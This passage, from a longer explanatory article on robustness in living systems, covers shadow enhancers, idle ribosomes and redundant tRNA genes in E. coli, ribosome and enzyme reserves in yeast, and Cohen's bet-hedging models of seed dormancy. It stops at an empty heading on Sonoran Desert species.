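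Limb development can tolerate a large drop in a gene's output. *Spatial regulation by multiple Gremlin1 enhancers provides digit development with cis-regulatory robustness* reports that mice still grew five digits after enhancer deletions cut the output of *Gremlin1*, another limb gene, by about 80%.

Like the yeast deletions, enhancer deletions that cause no visible change can still reduce fitness. *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* describes mice that lacked enhancers whose sequence has barely changed in evolution. The mice were viable, but some had up to 15% less body mass during development, and some had 62% fewer of one type of brain cell. In another experiment, mice that lacked a limb enhancer had no gross limb defects but were smaller than normal.

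### What the difference between the parts adds

In the sum above, two identical enhancers would have worked as well as two different ones. The heat and half-dose experiments therefore show that embryos have a margin, but not that degeneracy is better than duplication. Having different parts matters when something that disables one leaves the other working.

Suppose each of two enhancers supplies half of a gene's activity, and the amount of each activating protein varies by about 20% from cell to cell. If both enhancers depend on the same protein, the gene's activity also varies by 20%. If they depend on two proteins that vary independently, the highs and lows partly cancel, and the variation falls to about 14% (20% divided by the square root of two). Losing a protein entirely would switch off both enhancers in the first case but only one in the second.

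In *Shadow enhancers can suppress input transcription factor noise through distinct regulatory logic*, Waymack, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect by measuring the activity of the fly gene *Krüppel* in living embryos with different arrangements of its two enhancers. The enhancers acted largely independently, and fluctuations in the transcription factors were an appreciable source of noise in the gene's activity. *Enhancer Trajectories in Lineage Commitment*, a 2026 review, concludes that some pairs of shadow enhancers reduce noise because the two enhancers depend on partly different transcription factors, and that these pairs keep noise low over a range of temperatures.

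Some pairs offer less of this protection than others. Enrico Cannavò and colleagues recount in *Shadow Enhancers Are Pervasive Features of Developmental Regulatory Networks* that researchers spotted many of the early examples because the same transcription factors attached to both enhancers. Such a pair gives little protection against the loss of a shared factor. At other genes, the overlapping enhancers use clearly different factors.

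### Backup from parts with jobs of their own

Even a useful backup can be lost to mutation, as identical copies usually are. Parts that differ in some of what they do may last longer. Suppose one enhancer switches a gene on in muscle and gut, and another in gut and skin. Losing the first harms the muscle and losing the second harms the skin, so selection keeps both. The gut then has two enhancers, even if the backup never helped any fly leave more offspring.

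Cannavò and colleagues searched the fly genome and predicted 1,055 shadow enhancers in the tissue that forms muscle, belonging to 64% of the genes they examined. In a larger collection of fly enhancers that had been tested in embryos, neighbors often had overlapping activity, but they had identical activity no more often than expected by chance. We would expect this if exact duplicates soon decay and partial overlaps last.

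The researchers also compared DNA between species and found about 10% fewer changes in shadow enhancers than in enhancers without backup. Selection had therefore been removing mutations from shadow enhancers at least as strongly. If they were mere spares, mutations should have accumulated in them faster. However, shadow enhancers tend to belong to important developmental genes, whose control DNA changes slowly anyway.

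The overlap still gives some protection. Among 205 inbred lines from a wild fly population, deletions had hit 151 shadow enhancers and 27 enhancers without backup, and the flies with these deletions survived, at least in the laboratory. After adjustment for the larger number of shadow enhancers, their odds of having a deletion were about one and a half times those of enhancers without backup, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

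Selection may preserve these enhancers because each has its own job or because flies do better when the gene's output is reliable, and their slow change doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Cannavò and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and suggest that some robustness may be an unavoidable by-product when a complicated pattern of gene activity needs several enhancers.

The by-product explanation is incomplete here for the same reason as it was for duplicated genes that divide their work. A mutation could remove the second enhancer's activity in the gut without affecting its work in the skin. The overlap can last if both tissues depend on the same binding sites, because a mutation that disrupted the gut activity would then also harm the skin. Otherwise the overlap itself must sometimes be useful.

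The neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued more broadly in 2001, as Whitacre reports in *Degeneracy*, that overlapping functions arise in evolved systems without anyone having to add them. An engineer usually gives each component one job and removes side effects, so that cause and effect are easy to follow, and then adds identical spares where a failure would be serious. Evolution has no such plan, so a protein or a stretch of DNA can affect many processes, and several different parts can contribute to the same one.

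Whitacre builds on this argument by claiming that overlaps let a system shift spare capacity between tasks. Suppose some proteins can do tasks A and B, and others can do B and C. If demand for A rises while C has capacity to spare, a B/C protein can switch from C to B, which frees an A/B protein to switch from B to A. Spare capacity at C then helps with A, although no protein can do both. If each task had its own group of identical specialists instead, each would need its own reserve.

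In Whitacre's simulations with Axel Bender, degenerate proteins often had a large advantage, with orders of magnitude more new forms within reach of mutation. But Whitacre and Bender built the overlaps into the model from the start, so the simulations show what degeneracy can do once it exists but can't show that selection would produce or maintain it.

### Several binding sites without a direct benefit

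Control DNA can also become redundant without any direct benefit to the organism. Paixão and Azevedo (2010), in *Redundancy and the Evolution of Cis-Regulatory Element Multiplicity*, modeled the short sites within control DNA where a single transcription factor attaches. In their simplest case, an essential gene has two possible sites, each of which works only if all six of its DNA letters are correct. The gene needs only one working site, and a second provides no direct benefit.

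Each site has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, of which 4,095 are wrong. There are therefore 2 × 4,095 = 8,190 genotypes with one right site and one wrong one, and only one genotype with both sites right. The genotype with two right sites has an advantage, because no single mutation can kill its offspring. In the others, half of all mutations at the two sites hit the only working one and are fatal. This selection for mutational robustness makes the redundant genotype about twice as common as any one of the others.

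But the redundant genotype competes with 8,190 others. Paixão and Azevedo give its final share of the population as 0.012%. That is the share it would have if all 8,191 genotypes were equally common, so doubling should bring it to about 0.024%. In either case, selection for mutational robustness can't make redundancy common here.

Changing the assumptions makes redundancy much more common. Adding sexual reproduction can be enough. If one parent has only the left site working and the other only the right, recombination between the sites produces some offspring with both working and some with neither. The offspring with neither die, whereas a parent with both working sites always passes on at least one. Redundancy also becomes more common if the transcription factor tolerates imperfect sites, because many more sequences then work. Very long stretches of control DNA will contain extra sites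 by chance.

Even a tiny direct advantage to having both sites can also preserve them. It only has to exceed the rate at which mutation breaks one of the two, provided the population is large enough that drift doesn't outweigh selection.

Paixão and Azevedo checked these ideas against the yeast genome. Multiple sites for the same factor were about 40% more common than expected by chance. They occurred more often where recombination was frequent and near genes with high output, which fits both the effect of recombination and a direct benefit from higher activity. But genes with multiple sites had less stable activity when other genes were disturbed, whereas we'd expect more stable activity if selection had favored the extra sites for reliability. This evidence is correlational, and Paixão and Azevedo point out that deleting the extra sites would be a more direct test.

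The model applies less well to the fly enhancers. A six-letter sequence can easily arise by chance, but an enhancer of several hundred letters contains many sites and is much less likely to arise that way. It can instead arise from a longer piece of DNA that already contains useful sites. *Independent Transposon Exaptation Is a Widespread Mechanism of Redundant Enhancer Evolution* traces at least 31% of redundant enhancer pairs in humans, and 17% in mice, to transposons, which are stretches of DNA that can move or copy to new places in the genome. In virtually all of these pairs, the two enhancers came from different transposons, so they differed from the start. Most redundant enhancers in these mammals are also specific to one species. Some may therefore be so recent that selection has had little time to remove them, which can't be true of the fly enhancers that have changed so little between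 species.

Recent work has not settled why shadow enhancers persist. *Two coacting shadow enhancers regulate twin of eyeless expression*, a 2024 fly study, lists three proposed benefits: reliable gene activity, the ability to combine different signals, and a better compromise between low noise and an accurate response. *Enhancer Trajectories in Lineage Commitment* puts more weight on reliability and says that many shadow enhancers converge on the same output instead of dividing up the work. To distinguish the reliability explanation from the by-product explanation, researchers would have to remove only an enhancer's overlapping activity, leave its other functions intact, and count the flies' offspring under the range of conditions wild flies meet.

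## Gut bacteria: idle ribosomes and extra gene copies

Biologists can run that kind of experiment far more easily on bacteria than on flies. A bacterium's growth rate is a reasonable measure of its fitness while food lasts, and researchers can easily change the food. The gut bacterium *E. coli* also makes more protein-building machinery than it uses, and the excess takes substantial resources to make.

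The cell's main machine for making protein is the ribosome, a complex of proteins and RNA (a chemical relative of DNA). The cell first copies a gene into a strand called messenger RNA. A ribosome then moves along the strand and joins amino acids, the building blocks of protein, in the order the gene specifies. Smaller RNA molecules called transfer RNAs, or tRNAs, bring the amino acids. A growing *E. coli* cell has about 30,000 ribosomes, according to *Rippling life on a dormant planet*. They make all of the cell's protein, including the proteins in new ribosomes, so a well-fed cell can grow only as fast as its ribosomes allow.

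When *E. coli* grows slowly, however, up to 80% of its ribosomes make no protein. In *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments*, Mori, Schink and colleagues (2017) took this figure from earlier measurements by Xiongfeng Dai and colleagues and tried to explain why the cell keeps so many idle ribosomes.

### What unneeded protein costs

Growth rates in this research are per hour. The doubling time in hours is 0.69 divided by the rate, so a population growing at 1.0 per hour doubles every 42 minutes.

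Unneeded protein slows growth because the concentration of protein in the cell stays about constant, so when one protein takes a larger share, others must take a smaller one. In the model that Mori and colleagues use, ribosomes and their helper proteins can make up at most 48% of the cell's protein, because the cell needs the rest for other work. Each percentage point of useless protein comes out of that 48%. A cell with 12% useless protein therefore grows a quarter more slowly than it otherwise could, and a cell with 48% would not grow at all. Experiments support this linear decline, including one in which researchers made *E. coli* produce large amounts of an enzyme it had no use for.

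By this rule, even 1% of useless protein slows growth by about 2%. Bacterial populations are usually large enough for selection to overcome drift and remove a disadvantage of that size, so weak selection alone can't explain why idle ribosomes persist.

### How much of the cell is idle

The share of ribosomes that are idle falls as the cell grows faster. Mori and colleagues estimate that at any growth rate, about 7% of the cell's protein is ribosomal protein beyond what growth requires. At a growth rate of 0.1 per hour, growth requires only about 1.7%, so roughly four-fifths of the ribosomal protein is surplus. At 2.45 per hour, growth requires about 41%, so only a seventh is surplus.

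Hu, Dourado and colleagues (2020) give lower estimates in *The protein translation machinery is expressed for maximal efficiency in Escherichia coli*. They put the deactivated share at under 20% in moderate to fast growth and almost 50% at the slowest growth they examined, excluding ribosomes that could start work but had no messenger RNA to read. *Protein degradation sets the fraction of active ribosomes at vanishing growth* gives another reason to lower the estimates for slow growth. Even a cell that has stopped growing must replace proteins that break down, which keeps some ribosomes active.

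Hu and colleagues also calculated which mix of ribosomes, tRNAs and other parts could make protein at the observed rate with the lowest total mass. Their model, which had no adjustable parameters, predicted the number of active ribosomes to within 14% on average. So selection seems to have kept the working part of the machinery close to the minimum, which makes it harder to dismiss the idle part as waste that selection failed to remove.

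Some of the idle ribosomes are in storage. When food runs out, proteins called hibernation factors help many ribosomes join into inactive pairs, as *Ribosome Protein Composition Mediates Translation during the Escherichia coli Stationary Phase* describes. Others may have stalled for lack of amino acids, one of several explanations listed in *Growth-rate dependency of ribosome abundance and translation elongation rate in Corynebacterium glutamicum*. In either case, an idle ribosome is useful as a reserve only if it can resume work soon after food arrives.

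Idle ribosomes are only part of the cell's unused capacity. O'Brien, Utrilla and Palsson (2016), in *Quantification and Classification of E. coli Proteome Utilization and Unused Protein Costs*, estimated how much of the cell's total protein goes unused. They used measurements of protein amounts in 16 conditions, including eight food sources and stresses such as heat and acid. They then used a computer model to calculate which proteins the cell needed for growth in each condition. In some conditions, nearly half of the protein mass was unused.

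The protein amounts were measured, but the division into used and unused was inferred from the model, so an enzyme whose useful job the model leaves out would count as unused. O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish proteins that do nothing for growth from those that work below capacity. Both kinds of slack decreased as growth rate rose.

This slack accounts for much of the difference in growth between conditions. When O'Brien and colleagues assumed the same amount of slack everywhere, their model's predictions for the eight food sources correlated poorly with the measured growth rates, at 0.39. When they included the estimated amount of unused protein in each condition, the correlation across all 16 conditions was 0.82. It rose to 0.98 when they also allowed for enzymes working below capacity, but they used the model to estimate how far below capacity the enzymes were working, so this figure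 is a less independent test of the model.

Much of the unused protein would be useful if conditions changed. Some of it is for taking up and digesting foods that are not present, and some protects against stress. When carbon is scarce, *E. coli* makes more of the proteins for using other carbon sources. In simulations by O'Brien and colleagues, this preparation helped carbon-starved cells when a new carbon source appeared, but preparing for new nitrogen sources did not.

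### Bacteria selected for speed

If unused protein slows growth, selection for fast growth in a constant environment should reduce the amount of unused protein. O'Brien and colleagues checked this in *E. coli* strains that an earlier experiment had evolved in a simple medium with glucose as the only sugar. The strains' growth rates had risen from about 0.7 to about 1.0 per hour, which shortened their doubling time from about an hour to about 42 minutes.

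The strains reduced their spare capacity in more than one way. All except strain 8 cut the share of their gene activity that went to unused proteins. All the strains also tended to get more work out of each enzyme. Strain 8 did so more than most of the others, and the strains with the smallest increases had generally cut unused proteins the most.

These results are indirect because O'Brien and colleagues had no protein measurements for the evolved strains. They estimated protein from messenger RNA and used the same model to decide what was unused. They also did not show how much of the faster growth came from reducing unused protein. But the reduction is what we would expect if making unneeded protein slows growth, and it is consistent with other evolution experiments, in which bacteria also reduced the activity of genes for swimming and for digesting sugars that were absent.

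Glucose medium was already among the conditions with the least unused protein. Even there, laboratory evolution could remove some of the unused protein that the ancestral strain had kept. That strain's ancestors had lived in places where the food changed.

### What the reserve does when food arrives

*E. coli* in the gut gets plenty of food for a few hours after a meal and little at other times. Mori and colleagues studied what happens when food arrives and why the cells' ribosomes matter then.

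In this account, a starved cell that suddenly gets rich food starts growing faster in two stages. First, the food supplies amino acids almost at once, so the idle ribosomes start working and growth jumps. Then the cell has to build more ribosomes, which is slow at first and then accelerates because only ribosomes can make ribosomal proteins. A cell that starts with few ribosomes therefore takes a long time to reach full speed, however good the food is.

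The size of the first jump should depend on how many ribosomes the cell already has. If λ₀ is the growth rate just after the food arrives and λ_f is the final growth rate, then

λ₀ = λ_f × (ribosomal share before the food arrives) / (ribosomal share at full speed).

Mori and colleagues tested this by moving *E. coli* from ten poorer media into the same rich broth. The cells grew at 0.06 to 0.91 per hour before the move and eventually reached 2.45 per hour in the broth. The researchers estimated λ₀ from each growth curve, and it agreed reasonably well with the prediction from ribosome content, which they had measured separately.

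The slowest cells had been doubling about every 11.5 hours. Their growth rate jumped to about 0.52 per hour, a doubling time of 80 minutes. The predicted rate for cells relying only on their reserve was 0.43 per hour, so the idle ribosomes start working quickly.

The reserve also slows the bacteria when they are growing at their fastest. Without it, the model gives a top growth rate of about 2.9 per hour. The 7% reserve takes up about a seventh of the room available for ribosomes and lowers the top rate by 0.43 per hour, to about the measured 2.45. The population then doubles every 17 minutes instead of every 14. The 2.9 is a calculation, since nobody has grown an *E. coli* strain without the reserve and timed it.

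Zhu and Dai (2024), in *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, describe how the cell comes to have this reserve. The genes for ribosomal RNA have two control switches. One turns down when food is scarce, and the other stays partly on regardless. Mori and colleagues point out that changing the strength of a switch like the second one would easily adjust the reserve. If they are right, selection could probably have shrunk the reserve had a smaller one been an advantage.

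### The best reserve for a feast of a given length

A larger reserve helps at the start of a feast and slows growth throughout it, so the best size depends on how long feasts last. Let r be the reserve expressed as a growth rate, which is the amount by which it lowers the top rate. For *E. coli*, r is 0.43 per hour. Let R be the top growth rate without a reserve, 2.9 per hour. For cells that were barely growing before a feast of T hours, the equations of Mori and colleagues give

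mass after the feast / mass before it = 1 + (r/R) × (e^((R−r)T) − 1).

The table shows the result for three sizes of reserve.

| Reserve, as a share of protein | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 times | 12 times | 175 times |
| 7% | 2.6 times | 22 times | 247 times |
| 15% | 3.0 times | 18 times | 124 times |

Cells with the largest reserve do best in a one-hour feast, but those with a 7% reserve overtake them by the second hour. Cells with a 2% reserve eventually grow fastest and overtake the 7% cells after a little more than four hours.

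When the feast lasts more than about an hour, the mass at the end is nearly proportional to r × e^(−rT). The first factor is the benefit of starting with more ribosomes, and the second is the cost of growing more slowly for T hours. To find the best r, take the logarithm, which is ln r − rT. Its slope is 1/r − T, and this is zero when

r = 1/T.

So the best reserve, expressed as a growth rate, is one divided by the length of the feast. The observed reserve of 0.43 per hour is best for a feast of 1/0.43 hours, or about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Mori and colleagues give the range as 2 to 3 hours. For an eight-hour feast, the best r is 0.125 per hour, which corresponds to about 2% of the cell's protein. After such a feast, cells with the 2% reserve would have about three times the mass of cells with the 7% reserve. (In the model even the 7% cells would have multiplied their mass about 60 million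 times by then, so in nature the food would probably run out first.)

Feasts vary in length, and their effects compound from one to the next. If all feasts last more than an hour or so, the same calculation gives a best reserve of one divided by their average length. This reserve maximizes the long-run growth rate, though it can be far from the best for any particular feast.

The flow of food from the small to the large intestine peaks shortly after a meal and falls considerably within a few hours. This fits the 2 to 3 hours for which the reserve would be best. Mori and colleagues suggest that this "coincidence" may mean selection has adjusted the reserve to meals.

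The match is suggestive, but it does not test the explanation. Mori and colleagues already knew the size of the reserve when they compared it with the gut, and the timing of food there is only roughly known. The model would also have allowed some other answers, because a 7% reserve gives at least about 90% of the best possible growth for any feast up to roughly three and a half hours. The best reserve also depends on the food, and is smaller if the cells were growing fast before the feast and larger if the feast is less rich.

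To test this properly, researchers could let populations of *E. coli* evolve with periods of plentiful food that differ in length, and check whether populations given longer periods end up with smaller reserves. Comparing species might also help. Mori and colleagues mention an earlier finding that soil bacteria quick to respond to food have more copies of ribosomal RNA genes than slower ones.

Their model also leaves out any burden the reserve places on cells between feasts, because it assumes the cells barely grow then. However, a reserve can be a heavy burden when food is poor but still allows some growth.

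### When extra gene copies help and when they hurt

*E. coli* also has multiple copies of the genes for building this machinery. The common laboratory strain has seven copies of the ribosomal RNA genes and up to six of each tRNA gene, according to the Max Planck Society's *The benefit of redundancy in biological systems*. These look like backups, and several make exactly the same product.

Raval, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The layered costs and benefits of translational redundancy*, measured how gene deletions affected growth in 43 bacterial strains, each lacking one or more genes for tRNAs, ribosomal RNA or the enzymes that modify tRNAs. Some of those enzymes let one type of tRNA do the work of another, so the deleted genes included both identical copies and backups of a different kind.

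Twenty strains each lacked one tRNA gene. In a rich medium with plenty of glucose and amino acids, 18 of the 20 grew significantly more slowly than normal *E. coli*, and the average growth rate of all 20 was about 15% lower. With half as much glucose and amino acids, the average loss nearly disappeared.

In poor media the effect was often the opposite. Raval and colleagues tested the 20 strains and three others that each lacked several tRNA genes on succinate, glycerol and galactose, foods on which normal *E. coli* grows slowly. Of these 23 strains, 7 grew faster than normal on succinate, 15 on glycerol and 9 on galactose. Only two or three grew more slowly. The strains that lacked several genes tended to have the largest losses in growth rate in rich media and the largest gains in poor ones. Deleting four of the seven sets of ribosomal RNA genes, along with the tRNA genes among them, also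 slowed growth in rich media and sped it up in poor ones.

The explanation is similar to the one for idle ribosomes. In rich food, tRNA supply limits how fast the cell can make protein, so every tRNA gene copy helps. In poor food, the limit is the shortage of nutrients, and a cell with extra copies uses some of those nutrients to make tRNA it doesn't need. The researchers tested this by timing how fast ribosomes built a particular protein. In a rich broth, the strains with fewer tRNA genes built it more slowly than normal cells, while on glycerol many built it faster.

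Raval and colleagues measured the tRNAs in four of the strains and found that the cells did not turn up the remaining gene copies enough to make up for the missing ones. In normal cells, the balance between different tRNAs changed little with the food, which suggests that cells do not turn the extra genes down when food is poor. The number of gene copies therefore largely fixes how much of each tRNA the cell can make. Selection can preserve extra copies because they help in rich food, but they remain a burden in poor food.

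The time in poor food needed to outweigh time in rich food depends on growth rates as well as percentages. Suppose that deleting an extra gene copy slows growth by 15% in rich food, where normal cells grow at 2 per hour, and speeds it by 10% in poor food, where they grow at 0.2 per hour. (The figures for poor food are only illustrative.) Compared with normal cells, the strain without the extra copy grows 0.3 per hour slower in rich food and 0.02 per hour faster in poor food. One hour in rich food therefore cancels out 15 hours in poor food, so selection could preserve the extra copy even if rich food were fairly rare.

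Raval and colleagues also moved 27 strains between rich and poor media while they were growing. After a move to a poor medium, 10 strains grew faster than normal cells and 16 grew about as fast. After a move to a rich medium, 11 grew more slowly in at least one of the tests and only two grew faster. We would expect this if the extra genes help the cell take advantage of plentiful food.

The results do not support a simple rule that extra copies help in rich food and hurt in poor food. In two richer, more complex broths, only 10 of the 20 single-deletion strains differed from normal in at least one broth, and six of those grew faster. In *Systematic analysis of tRNA transcription unit deletions in E. coli*, Tiefenbacher, Pezo and colleagues (2024) tested all 43 units in which the cell reads its tRNA genes, including some units that contain several genes. They could delete 33 of them without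 killing the cell, and 21 of the resulting strains grew much like the parent strain. But they sorted the strains only into broad groups, so they could have missed small differences. Two deletions also clearly slowed growth in a simple glucose medium, where a spare might have seemed least necessary.

An extra copy of a gene can't always serve as a backup. One of the essential units contains five of the six genes for one type of tRNA. Deleting the unit leaves the sixth, identical gene in place, but the cell still dies, evidently because one copy can't supply enough of the tRNA.

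The same dosage effect seems to preserve many duplicated ribosomal genes in yeast. The bacteria's extra copies are redundant when food is scarce, but they provide reserve capacity for when it is plentiful.

### Reserves in yeast

Baker's yeast also makes more ribosomes than it uses. Metzl-Raz, Kafri and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of cellular resource allocation revealed by condition-dependent proteome profiling*, compared its proteins in 15 conditions, in which cells divided every 1.5 to 6.5 hours. Ribosomal proteins made up about 30% of all protein in fast-growing cells and less in slower ones. The researchers extended this trend to zero growth, where about 8% would remain, and concluded that cells keep this 8% in reserve at every growth rate, so about a quarter of the ribosomal protein is idle even when yeast grows fast.

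That conclusion assumes that active ribosomes work at the same speed in all conditions, but earlier measurements of that speed had conflicted. As a check, Metzl-Raz and colleagues separated ribosomes working in groups along a messenger RNA from single ribosomes and loose parts, which are mostly inactive. By this measure, 18% of ribosomes were inactive in fast-growing cells, and the share was higher in slow-growing cells. These results are close enough to the estimate to support it.

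Yeast also seems to draw on its reserve of idle ribosomes before food runs out. In growing cultures, the share of ribosomal protein began to fall about four hours before growth slowed. The cells kept dividing at the same rate with fewer ribosomes, presumably because a larger share of the ribosomes was working, though each may also have worked faster.

Comparing fast-growing and slow-growing cells makes it hard to distinguish a reserve from the ordinary effects of growth rate. Yu, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Nitrogen limitation reveals large reserves in metabolic and translational capacities of yeast*, avoided this problem by holding the growth rate at 0.2 per hour in vessels with a constant inflow of fresh medium. They then reduced the nitrogen, which cells need to make protein and RNA. Protein content fell to half its original level and messenger RNA to a quarter before levelling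 off. The yeast grew at the same rate throughout, so Yu and colleagues counted the lost protein and messenger RNA as reserve.

The cells also consumed glucose 2.5 times as fast with half as much of the enzymes that ferment it, so each enzyme was doing about five times as much work. This implies that the original cells had been using only about 20% of these enzymes' capacity. In a computer model, about 30% of the capacity of metabolism as a whole was unused.

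The 50% figure for protein probably overestimates the idle machinery. Yu and colleagues measured protein per gram of dry yeast, and yeast that is short of nitrogen stores much more carbohydrate, which lowers the protein share even if no protein is lost. A cell with less protein also has less to make at each division. For the enzymes, we can't tell from the data whether an enzyme was surplus or was working slowly for lack of glucose. Earlier experiments suggest that some of the enzyme was surplus. When yeast evolved under a constant shortage of sugar, some strains lost most of their glucose-processing activity, down to as little as 13% of their ancestors' level.

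Reserves can also help when a cell must switch from one food to another. According to Zhu and Dai, many wild strains of baker's yeast make some of the enzymes for using galactose while they still have glucose. When the glucose runs out, these strains pause growth only briefly or not at all, whereas the laboratory strain stops growing while it makes the enzymes. The tradeoff is that the wild strains grow more slowly on glucose.

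Species that handle this trade-off differently can coexist. Zhu and Dai report an experiment in which two species of bacteria fed on two amino acids. With either amino acid alone, an *Acinetobacter* species displaced *Pseudomonas aurantiaca* because it grew faster. With both, the bacteria had to switch from one to the other, and *Pseudomonas* compensated for its slower growth by switching sooner. Neither species eliminated the other.

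## Desert plants and microbes: offspring held back against bad times

The idle ribosomes of *E. coli* are a reserve inside each cell that speeds up growth when food arrives. A parent can also keep a reserve among its offspring, as desert plants do with dormant seeds. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* describes this in annuals, which sprout, set seed and die within a year.

### A model of waiting seeds

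Dan Cohen worked out how many seeds a plant should hold back in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). In his model, a fraction g of the seeds in the soil germinates each year, and each of these yields Y new seeds, where Y depends on the weather. The rest stay dormant, and a fraction s of them survives until the next year. The number of seeds therefore changes each year by a factor of

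g × Y + (1 − g) × s.

Suppose Y is 10 in good years and 0.1 in bad ones, good and bad years are equally likely, and the seeds cannot detect which is coming. Suppose also that 90% of dormant seeds survive each year, so s is 0.9.

If all the seeds germinate, their number grows by an average factor of 5.05 a year, the highest average for any germination fraction g. But the yearly factors multiply, so one good year and one bad year take 100 seeds to 1,000 and back to 100. The long-run growth factor is √(10 × 0.1), or 1.0 a year, which means the lineage doesn't grow.

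If only 51% of the seeds germinate, the best fraction in this example, the lineage multiplies by about 5.6 in a good year and 0.49 in a bad one. The average yearly multiplier falls to about 3.0, but a good year and a bad year together multiply the seeds by 2.7, or about 1.65 a year. After five good years and five bad ones, in any order, the hedging plants have about 150 times as many seeds as they started with, while the plants that germinated everything have the same number as before.

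The average is misleading because a few lucky cases dominate it. After ten years, a seed from the plants that germinate everything has on average about 11 million descendants, compared with about 65,000 for the hedging plants. But nine-tenths of that 11 million comes from the one case in 1,024 in which all ten years are good. The plants that germinate everything leave more descendants than the hedging plants only if at least eight of the ten years are good, which has about a 5% chance of happening. Over a century, the odds against their doing so are more than a million to one.

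Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain. In the example, lowering the yield in bad years from 0.1 to 0.05 barely changes the average yield when all seeds germinate, which stays above 5. But the long-run growth factor falls to 0.71, so the population almost always dies out.

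All of this assumes that every seed meets the same weather. If the seeds scattered over many patches of desert with independent weather, about half of them would do well every year. Plants whose seeds all germinate each year would then multiply by about 5 annually, and the hedging plants by only 3. Dispersal can therefore replace dormancy as a way to spread risk. In *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms*, a review of flowering plants, Gianella, Bradford and Guzzon (2021) report that the two traits often trade off. In species with two kinds of seed, the kind that travels far often has little dormancy.

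### How common bad years must be

Bad years have to be common enough for waiting to pay. To find the threshold, suppose that all seeds germinate and a mutant plant appears that holds back a small fraction h. In a year with yield Y, the mutant's seeds multiply by (1 − h)Y + hs, while everyone else's multiply by Y. The ratio of the two is

1 + h × (s/Y − 1).

When h is small, the mutant gains in the long run if the average of s/Y exceeds 1, so a plant should hold seeds back in that case.

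The ratio s/Y compares what a dormant seed leaves with what a germinating seed leaves. In the example it is 0.09 in a good year and 9 in a bad one. If p is the share of bad years, selection keeps some seeds dormant only when 9p + 0.09(1 − p) > 1, which gives p > 0.102. If fewer than about one year in ten is bad, selection removes the dormant seeds, even though they would be very useful in a bad year.

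The table shows the best strategy for different frequencies of bad years.

| Share of bad years | Best share of seeds to germinate | Long-run growth factor at that share | Factor if all seeds germinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 88% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 76% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 51% | 1.65 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 27% | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The best fraction of seeds to germinate each year is close to the fraction of years that are good. Rees (1994) credits Cohen with showing that this holds whenever plants produce many seeds and bad years bring complete failure. In the last row, plants whose seeds all germinate each year soon die out, while plants that hold some seeds back still increase by about 10% a year.

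If a bad year kills every seedling, Y is 0 and s/Y is infinite. A plant should then hold back at least a few seeds, however rare such years are. This seems to conflict with the earlier point that selection can't maintain a reserve against very rare events, but the difference is that plants can make this reserve very small. If total failure comes once in 10,000 years, a plant can hold back one seed in 10,000. By the time the failure comes, its lineage has shrunk only to about 40% of its former share. (The population has to be large, or drift will outweigh such a small difference.)

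### Growth and survival are not the same

The long-run growth factor is calculated as if a population could shrink forever without reaching zero. Real populations consist of whole individuals, so they can die out. In *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) used simulations to test whether a higher growth factor always means better odds of survival.

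Steadier growth does not always help a population last longer. In one comparison, some populations of 100 individuals multiplied each generation by either 0.8 or 0.75, and others by either 0.5 or 1.2. Both kinds have a long-run growth factor of about 0.775 and eventually die out, but after about 15 generations, more of the variable populations were still alive. A shrinking population needs a lucky run of good years to last, and the steady populations could not have one because they shrank every generation.

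Okabe and colleagues also revisited a textbook example in which hedgers have a slightly higher long-run growth factor than specialists. The hedgers survived better for the first 30 generations, but after 40 generations one type of specialist survived better. The differences were so small that the researchers needed a million simulated populations to confirm them. They cite a 2025 study by Weissman and colleagues, which found that in a population of about 100 individuals, the type with the lower growth factor can be more likely to eventually take over when the factors differ by about 0.01.

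So the usual measure can give the wrong answer for small or declining populations, and for strategies that are nearly equal. The seed example is far from these cases, because the two growth factors differ by 0.65 and the hedging population is growing. Okabe and colleagues did not study populations with a growth factor above 1, and still consider the measure a useful guideline. In another of their examples, the populations that survived best divided their offspring between a risky habitat and a safe one, as bet-hedging theory predicts.

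### Reliable cues make hedging unnecessary

In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist*, Cohen extended his model to organisms that receive some information about their environment. We can see the effect by adding a cue to the example with equal numbers of good and bad years.

With a perfect cue, all the seeds germinate in good years and none in bad ones. The lineage then multiplies by √(10 × 0.9), or 3.0 a year, compared with 1.65 for the best hedge without a cue. If the cue is right only 80% of the time, the best plan is to germinate 88% of the seeds after a good sign and 15% after a bad one, which gives a growth factor of about 2.0. The plant responds to the cue but also hedges against the chance that it is wrong. Once the cue is right more than about 92% of the time, the best plan no longer includes hedging.

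Gianella and colleagues describe the same pattern in plants. Some plants in fire-prone areas keep their ripe seeds attached. Keeping them for less than ten years works well when fires come at irregular intervals longer than the plant's life. When fires are predictable, plants do better by keeping seeds longer or not keeping them at all.

Crops have lost much of their hedging because domestication favored seeds that germinate quickly and all at once. A farmer can store seed and sow again after a failure, so stored seed in effect replaces the reserve of dormant seed in the soil.

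One hedge can also reduce the need for another. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko, 2020) models plants that can spread germination within a season as well as over several years. Suppose that early seedlings produce three times as many seeds as late ones in six years out of ten, and die in the other four. If every seed germinates in its first year, the paper's formula gives 40% as the best share to sprout early. If only a fifth of the seeds germinate each year, the best share rises to 69% (assuming 90% survival of dormant seeds and five seeds per late seedling). The dormant seeds already protect the lineage, so more of the others can risk sprouting early. Spreading germination within a season doesn't reduce the need for dormancy, because sprouting late lowers the yield, which makes dormancy more useful.

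In the model, dormancy can evolve even when every year is suitable for reproduction, if early seedlings take space or water from later ones. This competition pushes plants to sprout early, which is risky, and dormancy limits that risk.

### Ten species in the Sonoran Desert

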